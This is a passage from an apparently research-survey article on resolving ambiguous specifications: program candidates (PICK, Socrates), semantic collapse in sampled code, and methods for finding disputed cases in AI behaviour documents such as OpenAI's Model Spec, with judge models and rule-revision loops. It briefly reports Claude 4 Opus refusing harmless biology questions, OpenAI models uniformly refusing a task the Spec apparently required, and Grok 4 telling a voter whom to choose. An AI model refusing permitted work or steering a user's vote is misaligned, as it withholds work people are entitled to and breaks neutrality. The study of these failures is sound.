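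The gains were largest on the first and third problems. In the first, 19 of the 50 people who chose from the list took a pattern that permits only words of even length, an error that is easy to miss when reading the pattern but obvious from one example. In the third, 32 of the 50 chose a date pattern although all four on the list were wrong. None of the 13 people in that group who regularly used regular expressions got both problems right.

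PICK made no significant difference on variable names. The results on times are less clear, because the statistical table shows a significant gain for the group without the list (p = 0.024) but the text reports none. On the accounts policy, both PICK groups did significantly better. On the grading policy, only the group with the list did, and on the servers policy, neither did. Only the gains on the "b" words and the dates would remain significant after a strict correction for the 21 comparisons in the two studies.

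The result on dates may also make PICK look better than it is. A participant who judges strings inconsistently tends to eliminate every candidate, and on this problem that counted as the right answer. In the policy study, where the right policy was always on the list, people who used PICK were two to four times as likely as the others to end with no policy. Prasad and colleagues did not test that difference for significance. They consider this outcome safer than choosing a subtly wrong policy, as the other group usually did, because the user at least knows that something needs attention.

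Seeing the candidates made no significant difference to participants' accuracy, although 44 of the 50 in each PICK group said it was or would be useful.

For temporal logic, the researchers reused problems and wrong answers from two earlier studies, in which people trained in the notation had written formulas about red, green and blue lights. Fifty crowdworkers, who were not assumed to know the notation, judged sequences of lights in PICK. They reached the right formula in 56% of cases, compared with 43% and 44% in the earlier studies. The difference was significant on one of the three problems, "red is on in exactly one state". But the trained participants had to write a formula, while the crowdworkers only had to recognise correct behaviour, with the right formula already among the candidates.

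Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may lack commitment or consult a language model. They showed the policies and light sequences as images to make copying harder. They also kept the policies short, although real ones can run to hundreds of lines, and computed the policy examples in advance because their prototype took several seconds to generate them. As in the TiCoder study, the researchers supplied much of the variety among the alternatives. They wrote the wrong "b" patterns and variable-name patterns, altered a correct policy in three systematic ways, and took the formulas from people's documented errors. A language model produced the alternatives only for times and dates.

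### One question about many inputs

Some inputs, such as a photograph of a crowd or a table with thousands of rows, are too large to judge at a glance, unlike a string or a request for access. Barnaby and colleagues designed their multiple-choice questions for these larger inputs. Their tool, Socrates, describes a kind of input in words and offers several possible results.

In their example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photographs except her own. She edits one photograph by hand, but the result also fits programs that spare anyone who is smiling, anyone with blonde hair, or whoever stands furthest to the left. Socrates describes an imaginary photograph of three people and asks whose face should stay clear:

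- Alice is blonde and smiling, and is not on the far left.
- Person X is smiling but not blonde, and is on the far left.
- Person Y is blonde but not smiling, and is not on the far left.

The program Alice wants spares only her. The smile rule spares Alice and X, the hair rule spares Alice and Y, and the position rule spares only X. The options are "only Alice", "Alice and X", "Alice and Y" and "none of the above", so one answer separates all four programs.

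A valid question must place every candidate under exactly one option. Socrates looks for questions with a high value of

1 − (largest share of candidates under one option) − λ × complexity

where λ determines how heavily a complicated question counts against itself. Without the penalty, the question for Alice scores 3/4, while a yes/no question can't exceed 1/2. In practice, Socrates first selects the description of the input and then the options, because searching for both together would take too long. The description must guarantee that two programs differ on every input that matches it, so an answer applies to a whole region of inputs.

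Socrates identified the intended program in all the tasks of its evaluation, which covered tables, structured data, image editing and image search, whereas earlier methods failed on up to 36%. Users answered its questions 38% more accurately. These results assume that the intended program is among the candidates. Users can't report that it is missing by choosing "none of the above", because the validity rule requires that option to stand for the remaining candidates. If Alice wanted only her own face blurred, she would choose "none of the above", and with these four candidates Socrates would select the program that leaves whoever stands on the far left unblurred.

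### A language model as the answerer

Even well-chosen questions take people time to answer, so ExPairT-LLM, which Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, uses a language model to answer them. The model compares two candidate programs at a time, for instance by choosing the better of two outputs for the same input, which is easier than working out an output from scratch. The comparisons form a tournament, so the tool can still select the right program when some of the model's answers are wrong.

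Repeating a comparison helps only if the model's errors are independent. In that case, if the model is right in 80% of comparisons, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time. But if it misreads the request in the same way each time, a hundred comparisons will all contain the same error.

Replacing the person with a language model is reasonable for a programming exercise whose text determines the right answer. The manager who asked for refunds within 30 days, though, did not say when the 30 days begin. A model can guess which reading is more common, but the manager has to decide which one the shop will follow. If the same model wrote the candidates, it will probably also choose the reading that most of them share.

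### When every sample makes the same choice

Mitsui (2026) objects in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* that methods like TiCoder depend on how the samples happen to differ. If every sample makes the same choice, no test can separate them. If they differ in some unrelated way, a test of that difference will rank highly.

Suppose the language model writes ten refund programs. All ten count the 30 days from the order date, but five round half a penny up and five round it down. A test about half-pennies splits the candidates evenly and gets TiCoder's highest score. A test about a kettle ordered 35 days ago and delivered 28 days ago scores 0, because all ten programs refuse the refund. A manager who meant 30 days from delivery would answer a question about half-pennies and then receive a program that refuses the refund for the kettle.

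Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured how often all the programs sampled from a model for the same task gave the same outputs on the test inputs. The samples, usually ten per task, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They call this agreement semantic collapse, and call it detrimental if the shared behaviour is wrong. For example, one task asked for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude's programs consistently returned the largest number, but the intended answer was the largest integer.

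On the original tasks from three standard sets of programming problems, detrimental collapse affected just over 3% of HumanEval, 10% to 16% of MBPP and 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench. When the MBPP requests were deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the rate was between 23% and 55%. These requests made the samples more varied on average, but all ten samples still behaved alike on half to three-quarters of the tasks.

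Many of the shared errors on LiveCodeBench probably reflect the difficulty of its competition problems rather than ambiguity, because removing information from the problems hardly changed the rate of detrimental collapse. The three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Richter and Papadakis also simulated clarification. Whenever GPT-4.1-mini's samples disagreed, the tool asked a question, and another language model with access to the intended program answered it. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the share of correct programs rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% achieved with the original requests. The samples agreed on a wrong program in 23.0% of tasks before any question, 37.3% after one and 48.7% at the end.

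That increase doesn't mean that the questions made the programs worse, because the questioning continues until the samples agree, and every task therefore ends with agreement on either a right program (51.3%) or a wrong one (48.7%). Before the questions, disagreement among the samples warned of many wrong programs, but afterwards there was no disagreement left to give that warning. In the 23.0% of tasks where the samples agreed on a wrong program from the start, the simulated user knew the answer but was never asked.

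### What restores variety

The simplest remedy is to draw more samples. If a model counts from the delivery date in 5% of its answers, ten samples miss that reading with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. Twenty-five samples miss it about 28% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini on the original MBPP tasks, Richter and Papadakis found that detrimental collapse fell from 19.6% with five samples to 8.5% with 25. A designer needs about 300 samples to be 95% sure that the chance of an unseen reading is below 1% per sample. Drawing 300 samples for each of the 378 MBPP tasks would have cost more than $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for ten samples each. A company can easily afford 300 samples for one refund policy, but a team that generates thousands of functions may not be able to afford 300 for each.

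Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, costs nothing extra. On MBPP, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced detrimental collapse from 15.1% to 10.3%. Very high temperatures often make the programs worse, so more of the differences between them are ordinary bugs.

Programs from different models may vary more than repeated samples from one model. Mitsui cites Orchid, a study of ambiguous requests in which two programs from the same model behaved differently on 28% of inputs and two programs from different models on 57%. PICK accepts candidates from any source, including several models and deliberate alterations of one candidate. Ideally, these alterations reproduce mistakes people are known to make, as in the temporal-logic study. Alterations don't depend on what the model tends to write, so if all ten refund programs count from the order date, a designer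 can change that one line to get the missing alternative.

To write a discriminating test case by hand, a designer must first suspect that a point is in doubt. Mitsui's method instead has a language model list the points that a request leaves open. For each point, the model writes two short programs meant to differ only there and proposes an input. A computer runs both programs and keeps the input only if the outputs differ. For a function that computes the volume of a sphere, one open point is what to do with a negative radius. A radius of 3.5 gives the same output from both programs, so the computer discards it. A radius of −2 gives an error from one and −33.51 from the other, and the user chooses between these results. The chosen result becomes part of the instructions for the final program and also a test of it.

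Mitsui tested the method on 40 small tasks, each with one known open point and two reference programs that resolve it differently. When the models only listed the open points and proposed an input for each, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 produced an input that separated the reference programs in 77.5% to 90% of tasks. Some failures were inputs that could not reveal the difference. For example, when asked whether a function may reorder the list it receives, a model proposed a call that returns the same value either way. With the two contrasting programs, each model succeeded on 37 of the 40 tasks. Of 600 ordinary test suites that three language models wrote for these tasks, 42.7% had no test that separated the two readings.

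The second half of Mitsui's objection applies to this method too. One task asked for the nth digit of a fraction and left open whether counting starts at 0 or 1. One model's input separated the two reference programs only because one of them had a bug for fractions greater than 1. Allowing for this and similar cases, 34 and 36 of the 40 inputs tested the intended decision. Only 37% to 40% of the points that passed the check concerned the known decision, so a user would face about two and a half questions in total for each one about that decision. Some of the other questions may raise real issues, but Mitsui did not measure how much work they create, or compare the method with TiCoder.

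A language model also drafted the 40 tasks, so they contain only open points that a model can identify. A point that no model lists leads to neither a contrasting pair nor a question.

Variety may also depend on the form of the candidates. Mitsui considers this the most serious limit on his argument, because the evidence of collapse comes from program code. In VeriMed, another study he cites, a model translated each of 64 requirements for medical devices into formal logic five times, and 12 requirements produced more than one version. The other 52 may have been clear, or the model may have misread them the same way each time.

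In PICK, a user can supply what the samples lack by adding their own examples at any time. If the user accepts an example that every candidate forbids, it counts against all of them. The manager of the refund shop, for instance, could enter the kettle that arrived 28 days ago. If no candidates remain, the user rewrites the request, and PICK sends it to the language model with the earlier verdicts. PICK then checks the new candidates against those verdicts, so the user does not have to judge the same examples again.

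## Finding disputed cases in written rules for language models, 2025–2026

In PICK, every candidate is a pattern or a formula, so a computer can work out exactly where two of them differ. Companies that develop language models write their behaviour rules in ordinary prose. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Each company has one text, and the candidates are different readings of it. Nobody has listed these readings, so no solver can construct a conversation on which two of them differ or prove that none exists.

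A formal version of the rules would make it possible to search for disputed cases. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) models a communication protocol by the sequences of events that its specification generates. A question about the protocol is specified if one rule applies. Otherwise there is a gap, where a rule is missing, or a fork, where the text allows incompatible readings. The formal model locates the gap or fork, but a person still has to decide whether the writers left the point open on purpose.

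For prose rules, researchers use language models in place of the solver. They generate many cases and look for those where several models behave differently, or where several models judge the same behaviour differently.

### What the documents offer for unclear cases

In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) count OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents as the only two that are official, up to date and public. They find that OpenAI's Model Spec has clearer rule headings than Anthropic's document and an explicit hierarchy, in which lower-ranking rules may not override those at the "root" level. A hierarchy can settle conflicts between rules of different rank, but not conflicts between rules of the same rank or disputes about what one rule means.

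The Model Spec also has a preamble about OpenAI's goals. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, models should not pursue these goals on their own initiative, but should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The preamble does matter when it is unclear how to apply the rules. This gives readers some basis for choosing between two interpretations of a rule, although people who share a goal can still disagree about which interpretation serves it.

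OpenAI also plans to keep adding test cases, especially from real use, that its models and the Model Spec "do not yet fully address". In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it announces that it will publish new versions of the Model Spec and its evaluation prompts in a public repository, so outsiders can run similar tests.

### Three hundred thousand requests

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used a four-step method to search for disputed cases on a much larger scale.

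1. They started from 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs.
2. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request that forces a trade-off between the two values. It also wrote versions in which the user clearly favours one of them. After the researchers removed refusals and incomplete results, more than 410,000 requests remained. They identified 300,000 that were different enough from one another to draw different behaviour.
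3. Twelve models answered each request: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.
4. For each of the two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers used these scales to score all twelve answers.

In one request, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph, without caveats, promising that a move to cloud computing "will definitely save us 50%". The two values are task adherence and business optimisation. A model favours task adherence if it writes the paragraph as requested, and gives it less weight if it insists on caveats.

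The disagreement on request x among a group of models M is

D(x, M) = max over the two values v of SD(scores of the models in M for v)

where SD is the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues counted disagreement as high from 1.5 upwards, which requires at least two models to be three or more points apart. The size of the group matters too. If four models score 5 and a fifth scores 1, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the request counts. If eleven models score 5 and a twelfth scores 1, it is only 1.1 and the request doesn't count.

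More than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced it among most of them. The researchers designed every request to set two values against each other, so these proportions do not describe ordinary use.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 language models reply "Depends" or "Equal Preference" when comparing values in the abstract, and the models did so in 48% to 100% of comparisons. Making them pick one of the two values would have recorded many of those replies as definite positions.

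### Checking the answers against the Model Spec

Zhang and colleagues compare their approach to query by committee, but their twelve models come from four companies and are not all interpreting the same document. To connect disagreement to a particular text, they checked answers from the five OpenAI models against the Model Spec of April 2025. Three judge models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received the complete document, a request and an answer, and labelled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if at least two judges labelled it non-compliant or ambiguous.

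The researchers drew 1,000 requests from each of three groups. The middle row of the table follows from the other two.

| Verdicts on the five OpenAI models | All requests | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some pass, some fail | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

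All five OpenAI models failed on 0.7% of the requests with low disagreement among the models and 9.7% of those with high disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues treat a request on which all five models fail as a likely sign of a fault in the document. If the answers vary widely and none complies with the document, perhaps no answer could. When the researchers read individual cases, they found rules that contradict each other. For example, when a request could be dangerous or could serve legitimate research, a model that helps may violate the safety rules, and a model that refuses violates the principle "assume best intentions".

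Most of the disagreement in the table has another explanation. In 77.0% of the requests in the last column, the judges accepted some answers and rejected others, so the document did separate good answers from bad ones, at least as the judges read it, and some models failed to follow it. In another 17.9%, the models answered differently and all passed. For example, when a user asked for instructions for building self-defence tools, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered nothing. Zhang and colleagues see this as a lack of detail in the document, but OpenAI might equally have meant to allow both answers.

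Every model failed on the remaining 5.1% of requests. If the five models failed independently and equally often, the 17.9% of requests with no failures would imply that each model fails 29% of the time, and all five would fail together on only 0.2% of requests. The much higher figure of 5.1% points to a common cause. Contradictory rules could be that cause, but the models also come from the same company, the same three judges assessed them all, and some requests are harder to answer well. The percentages alone are not enough to distinguish between these causes.

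### How far to trust the judges

The judges often disagreed with one another. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini. Two judges agreed 72.3% of the time on average. Judges who flagged answers at random, at their average rate of 40%, would agree 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa expresses agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that is possible:

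κ = (0.723 − 0.520) / (1 − 0.520) = 0.42

Researchers usually call this moderate agreement. The results therefore depend heavily on how many judges must object. All five models failed on 9.7% of high-disagreement requests when the majority decided, but on 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough.

Some of these disputes show where the Model Spec has more than one reading. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college, and an OpenAI model supplied it. The judge o3 accepted the response because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because it left out well-established science. One reading of the Model Spec's commitment to factual accuracy forbids only falsehoods, and the other also forbids deliberate omissions. The curriculum is a test case that discriminates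 between these readings, and a ruling from OpenAI would settle which one it meant.

No outside group of people ruled on the answers for the study as a whole. Zhang and colleagues checked the judges' disagreements themselves and attribute most of them to different interpretations rather than oversights. One of the judges, o3, was also one of the five models tested.

The judges may also have been too lenient because each read the whole document at once. Liao and colleagues tested six other judge models on 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec. Each model judged 500 conversations against the whole set and against each rule separately. In almost all the significant changes, models found fewer violations of a rule when it appeared among the others. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally considered safe for ten-year-olds and advised them to "try it for a few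 weeks". Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it read only the rule against regulated advice, but none when it read all 57 rules. If the judges in the earlier study behaved similarly, they missed some violations.

### Disagreement without a flaw, and a flaw without disagreement

Models can disagree about a request for reasons unrelated to their written rules. Zhang and colleagues compared Claude 4 Opus with Claude 4 Sonnet and found that Opus refused many more harmless biology questions, such as a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. They attribute the difference mainly to a separate safety filter that Anthropic had deployed with Opus and that rewriting the constitution would not have changed.

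If one model differs from all the others, a designer should probably examine that model first. Zhang and colleagues call a model an outlier if its score differs by at least four points from those of nine or more of the other eleven models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were outliers most often. Grok 4 told an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris, but this is weak evidence about whether the rules on political neutrality are clear. An even split among models that share a document is better evidence of an unclear rule.

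The opposite error, missing a disputed case because the models agree, is harder to notice. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues believe that the Model Spec required them to write it, because it includes the principle "present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". The Spec also gives an example in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. One could object that a business plan need not contain false claims, whereas this essay probably would. The text seems to support both positions, but a search for disagreement between models would have missed the case because they all refused. The ten refund programs that all counted from the order date had the same problem.

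A designer can reduce the effect of differences in how models behave by having them read the document and judge cases. Their training still affects how they read it, however. Liao and colleagues trained one judge model, Gemma-4-31B, to make its verdict on the whole rule set match its verdicts on the separate rules. The share of conversations with a mismatch fell from 70.9% to 37.5% without any change to the rules.

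### Patching the disputed clause

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, use disagreement between readers to fix written definitions. They work at Cisco on systems that label conversations as harassment, hate speech or non-violent crime. Each category has a "constitution", a detailed definition with worked examples. The harassment constitution is over 300 lines long and requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour.

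The repair loop works as follows.

1. Models from several companies label the same 200 to 300 conversations for a category.
2. An AI agent traces each disagreement to a section of the definition and drafts a change to the wording.
3. A person accepts, edits or rejects the change.
4. The models label the same conversations again, to show whether the change resolved the dispute or caused new ones.

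Berlin and Swanda insist on using models from different companies because related models share biases, so their agreement does not show that a text is clear. They also do not settle the text's meaning by majority vote. A disagreement only shows where a decision is missing, and a person then makes it.

Some patches amount to rulings on a type of case. For example, a quoted threat does not count as harmful content if the user is reporting it or asking for help with moderation, but a user who supplies a threat and wants the model to improve it shows harmful intent.

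The researchers compared labels based on the first version of the harassment definition and on version 1.5 with labels from four human annotators. The F1 score, which combines the share of harassing conversations a system finds with the share of its flags that are right, rose from 0.47 to 0.65. The share of harassing conversations missed fell from 65% to 48%, and the share of harmless ones flagged fell from 1.7% to 1.2%.

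Of the first version's 26 misses, 17 were requests for defamatory material about named politicians, which it missed because it excluded political criticism of public figures. If models all apply an exclusion in the same way, their verdicts won't differ, so a designer also needs people's verdicts to discover that a clear rule is wrong.

Berlin and Swanda also compared the full definition with a single paragraph. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations with the paragraph and 0.4 with the full definition, a 57-fold reduction. For GPT-5.4 and Opus, the rate fell from 24.1 to 1.0. Harassment occurs in only about 8.8 conversations per 1,000, so one remaining disagreement per 1,000 is not negligible. Part of the reduction may also come from the full definition being narrower. It limits flags to conversations where every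 element is unambiguously present, and models that flag fewer conversations have fewer chances to disagree.

Even with the full definitions, three leading models disagreed 191 times. The researchers examined a random sample of these disagreements and found that most were ambiguous. Typically, each model relied on a different provision of the same document. More than 20 disputes arose because one provision concerned the presence of slurs and another exempted educational uses. More than 30 involved role-play about real people. The definitions also state how cautious a labeller should be, but the models differed in how they interpreted "high" and "moderate" caution.

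In this study, four human annotators labelled 392 test conversations with the full definitions in front of them. They agreed less often than the models did. For non-violent crime, three annotators were not unanimous on 301 conversations per 1,000, compared with 84 for three models. Berlin and Swanda conclude that the annotators followed their intuition rather than the text. For example, three of the four did not flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free, although the definition covers piracy. That is a fair description if the definition is right, but a designer who is testing the definition could treat those three votes as evidence that the piracy clause is too broad.

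### Scoring a policy by the cases it leaves open

A designer who can revise only a few clauses needs to know which are least clear. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score, DELTA, for how much people disagree about what a policy implies for particular cases.

Each rater answers two questions about a case: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? A rater who thinks that the policy only permits the case gets a value of 1, and one who thinks that the policy only prohibits it gets 0. Suppose a school's policy bans AI for homework and a student uses AI to quiz herself. A rater may feel that the policy neither permits nor prohibits this, which gives a value of 0.5. If x̄ is the average over all raters, the disagreement on the case is

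d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

and the policy's DELTA score is the average of d over all cases. If 24 of 30 raters think that the policy only permits a case and six that it only prohibits it, x̄ is 0.8 and d is 0.64.

The value of d reaches its maximum of 1 when half the raters give 1 and half give 0, which suggests that the text supports two readings, or when every rater gives 0.5, which suggests that the text doesn't cover the case. Dong and colleagues show that d is exactly the sum of a part for differences between raters and a part for each rater's own indecision, so a designer can tell which problem a clause has.

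The choice of cases matters because any policy looks clear if all the cases are easy. Dong and colleagues give GPT-5 two alternative policies on the same subject and prompt it to write cases that comply with one and violate the other, if possible. When the policies have similar aims, the model has to exploit small differences in wording. It is in effect looking for discriminating test cases, but unlike a solver, it can't guarantee that the two policies really differ on a case. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then plays up to about 30 raters with opposing interests, such as a university administrator and a student activist.

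The researchers compared these simulated scores with human judgement on one subject, campus speech. They wrote 20 policies, ranging from vague promises of a "welcoming environment" to wording based on the legal test for incitement. American adults, divided evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents, applied the policies to 20 real controversies, with 30 people rating each policy. The rank correlation between the human and simulated scores was 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Asking a language model directly how ambiguous each policy was gave a much weaker correlation.

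With a correlation of 0.48, the score can help reviewers choose which clauses to examine first, but it can't establish that a clause is clear. People in this experiment ruled only on the real controversies, not on the cases GPT-5 wrote to separate two policies. Dong and colleagues also did not test the score on an AI developer's rules. OpenAI or Anthropic could try this by giving the model two proposed wordings of a clause and having the staff responsible for the document rule on the cases it writes.

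Writers sometimes leave a rule vague so that people with different views can support it. Dong and colleagues looked for this effect in four online public consultations, using simulated raters to score the statements. More ambiguous statements did not attract broader support across opposing groups. The data are only correlational, but they give writers of behaviour documents little reason to expect vagueness to win over critics.

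### RuleForge

Berlin and Swanda leave each decision about the wording to a person. Liao and colleagues automated the revision with a system called RuleForge, which sets two AI agents against each other. One agent searches for conversations that remain ambiguous under the current rules, and the other revises the rules to make them less ambiguous. A panel of judges decides whether each conversation breaks the rules, with "yes", "no" or "unsure". RuleForge measures ambiguity by the entropy of their verdicts:

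H = −Σ p log2 p

where p is the share of the panel that gives each verdict. If all twelve judges agree, the entropy is 0. An eleven-to-one split gives 0.41 and a six-to-six split gives 1. The revising agent tries to lower the entropy of the worst case the other agent can find.

Bad rules can easily lower entropy. For example, a rule that forbids every answer would leave the judges nothing to disagree about. RuleForge therefore penalises revisions that depart from the original intent, but it measures that departure with a scoring rubric instead of having the people who wrote the rules judge it.

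The twelve judges were a single model, Gemma-4-31B, given twelve prompts, each telling it to interpret rules in a different way. The same model also wrote the conversations and revised the rules, so Berlin and Swanda's warning about related models applies fully here.

Liao and colleagues ran RuleForge ten times on the 57 simplified rules and tested the two revised sets with the best training scores on 500 new conversations. They counted a judge as inconsistent when its verdict on the whole set differed from the strictest of its verdicts on the separate rules. The two revised sets removed the inconsistency on 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations and introduced it on 4.0%. The researchers did not report whether independent readers agreed more often.

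Both revised sets contained new rules about which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. These probably explain much of the improvement, because a judge no longer has to invent an order of priority. But setting priorities, such as whether honesty or kindness comes first, is one of the most important choices in a behaviour document, and here a language model made it. No people ruled on the conversations in the main experiment. Liao and colleagues say that people should supervise RuleForge and check every rule set it produces.

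### Adding examples to settle a dispute

Once someone has ruled on a disputed case, the simplest way to fix the document is to add the case as a worked example. The effect of that example on a language model is much less predictable than the effect of a ruling on a version space, which is exact.

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) measured a different kind of dispute, over whether a program can check a condition or whether it requires judgement. Four language models classified 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates American brokers. For example, a program can check "retain logs for 24 months" but not "the disclosure is adequate". Given a short definition of the distinction, the models were not unanimous on 65% of the AI Act conditions and 52% of the FINRA conditions.

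Rhodes then gave the models a longer guide with a decision procedure, five rules for borderline conditions and eight worked examples. Disagreement fell to 34% and 32%. With the guide, the models agreed unanimously on 71 conditions they had previously disputed, but they were right on only 57.7% of them. Always answering "a program can check it" would have been right on 74.6% of these. Where the models had agreed without the guide, they were right 88.8% of the time.

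Next, Rhodes replaced the eight examples with eight equally correct ones and kept the rest of the guide the same. The models now settled a different set of disputed conditions. Of the conditions they settled with either guide, they settled 63.3% with both. The reported figures imply that the models settled 50 conditions with both guides, 21 with only the first, and eight with only the second. With the second guide, the models' shared answers were right 75.9% of the time. Nobody could have predicted the difference by checking the examples for mistakes, because neither set contained any.

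The accuracy figures for these conditions are less certain than the overlap because only the accuracy figures depend on reference answers, which a language model assigned. The dispute was also about how to check a rule, not what the rule permits, and Rhodes tried only two sets of examples, so the result may not fully apply to the Model Spec. The vaccine essay suggests a similar problem there, because readers can accept the tobacco example and still disagree about whether it covers the essay.

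A designer can test whether examples added to the document help models judge other cases correctly. If the people responsible for the document rule on 40 disputed cases, the designer can add 20 of them as examples and withhold the rest. Models then read the revised document and judge the withheld cases. If the models agree with one another but not with the rulings, the examples have produced agreement on the wrong reading.

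## When the people asked have no settled answer, 1992–2026

Checking a revised document against withheld rulings makes sense only if the people who gave those rulings would give them again. Most of the methods so far assume that the person answering knows the right verdict on any case the algorithm selects. In 1992, Kevin Lang and Eric Baum reported the results of using an algorithm to question people who didn't know the right answers.

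### A blur between a 5 and a 7

Baum had proved that a learner can efficiently build small neural networks, with up to four hidden units, if it can choose which inputs to ask about. Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, found that the method could also learn far more complicated networks. In these tests, the correct answers came from a randomly generated target network. On the larger problems, ordinary training fit only 90% of the training data after 150 hours.

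The failed attempt at handwriting recognition that Freund and colleagues describe used the same method, but with people answering the questions. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) report in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that a typical question showed a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people's answers were very inconsistent.

An efficient search tends to produce such blurs. Suppose a learner has one image that is clearly a 5 and one that is clearly a 7. It can blend them half and half, ask which digit the result is, and keep halving the remaining range this way. Ten questions locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images, but after the first few, every question shows almost the same blur. Unlike a target network, people can't classify each blur exactly. Angluin and colleagues cite psychological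 research which found that people are typically inconsistent about where a concept's precise boundary lies.

A discriminating test case can be easy to judge. A photo of an empty wood in sunshine separates the rule "contains a tank" from the rule "taken in sunshine", and anyone can see that it contains no tank. But as the search narrows, the remaining candidates become more alike, and the cases that separate them move closer to the boundary. If only refund deadlines of 29, 30 and 31 days are left, the designer must ask about requests on days 30 and 31. A manager who has only "about a month" in mind will find those questions the hardest to answer.

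### How often people change their answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how consistently people answer moral questions. Participants decided which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. In the larger of the two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse.

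People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three pairs that the researchers had designed to be uncontroversial, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial pairs. At these average rates, and if each answer is independent, a person answering ten questions has about a 94% chance of giving their usual answer to all ten when the questions are uncontroversial, and about a 24% chance when they are controversial.

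Carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual ones. On one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for these answers and 9.1 seconds for their usual ones. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and found that people were less consistent when those weights made the two patients nearly equal.

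Because the order changed from one presentation to the next, the study can't separate the effect of order from the effect of time. Boerstler and colleagues cite other work in which people's kidney decisions varied with the kind and source of feedback they received. They also cite a study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8% to 20% of participants switched sides when asked again.

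### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose the manager's refund deadline is 30 days, and the designer searches the range from 0 to 1,023 days by halving it. If the manager mistakenly approves a request on day 512, the search ends at 512 days, even if the other nine answers are right. A mistaken approval on day 32 does much less harm, because the search ends at 32 days. But many sets of rules can't be put in order the way deadlines can, so one mistake about a borderline case can lead to a quite different rule.

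PICK's second vote protects against a single mistake. A more general remedy is to ask each question several times and go by the majority. If each answer is wrong with probability α, the search has n questions, and δ is the acceptable risk of any wrong majority, it is enough to ask each question R times, where

R ≥ ln(n/δ) / (2(1/2 − α)²)

This version comes from *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016). *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) gives a looser bound, twice as large. The following table gives the results for the ten questions about the deadline at a risk of 5%. The last column is calculated exactly, and its numbers are smaller than the formula's.

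| Error rate | Chance that ten single answers are all right | Repeats per question, by the formula | Repeats per question, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 14 | 5 |
| 10% | 35% | 17 | 7 |
| 20% | 11% | 30 | 15 |
| 40% | 0.6% | 265 | about 160 |

With an error rate of 10%, the manager must therefore give 70 answers instead of 10. The error rate may also rise during the search. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) notes that wrong answers and abstentions may both become more frequent near the threshold, and most questions in a halving search fall there.

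Nowak's better method keeps every candidate and gives each one a weight. The algorithm multiplies a candidate's weight by 1 − β if the candidate agrees with the answer and by β if it disagrees, where β is below 1/2. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Suppose the manager of the refund shop means R1 ("recent") but wrongly refuses case B. With β = 0.1, the weights of the four candidates change as follows.

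| Answer | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
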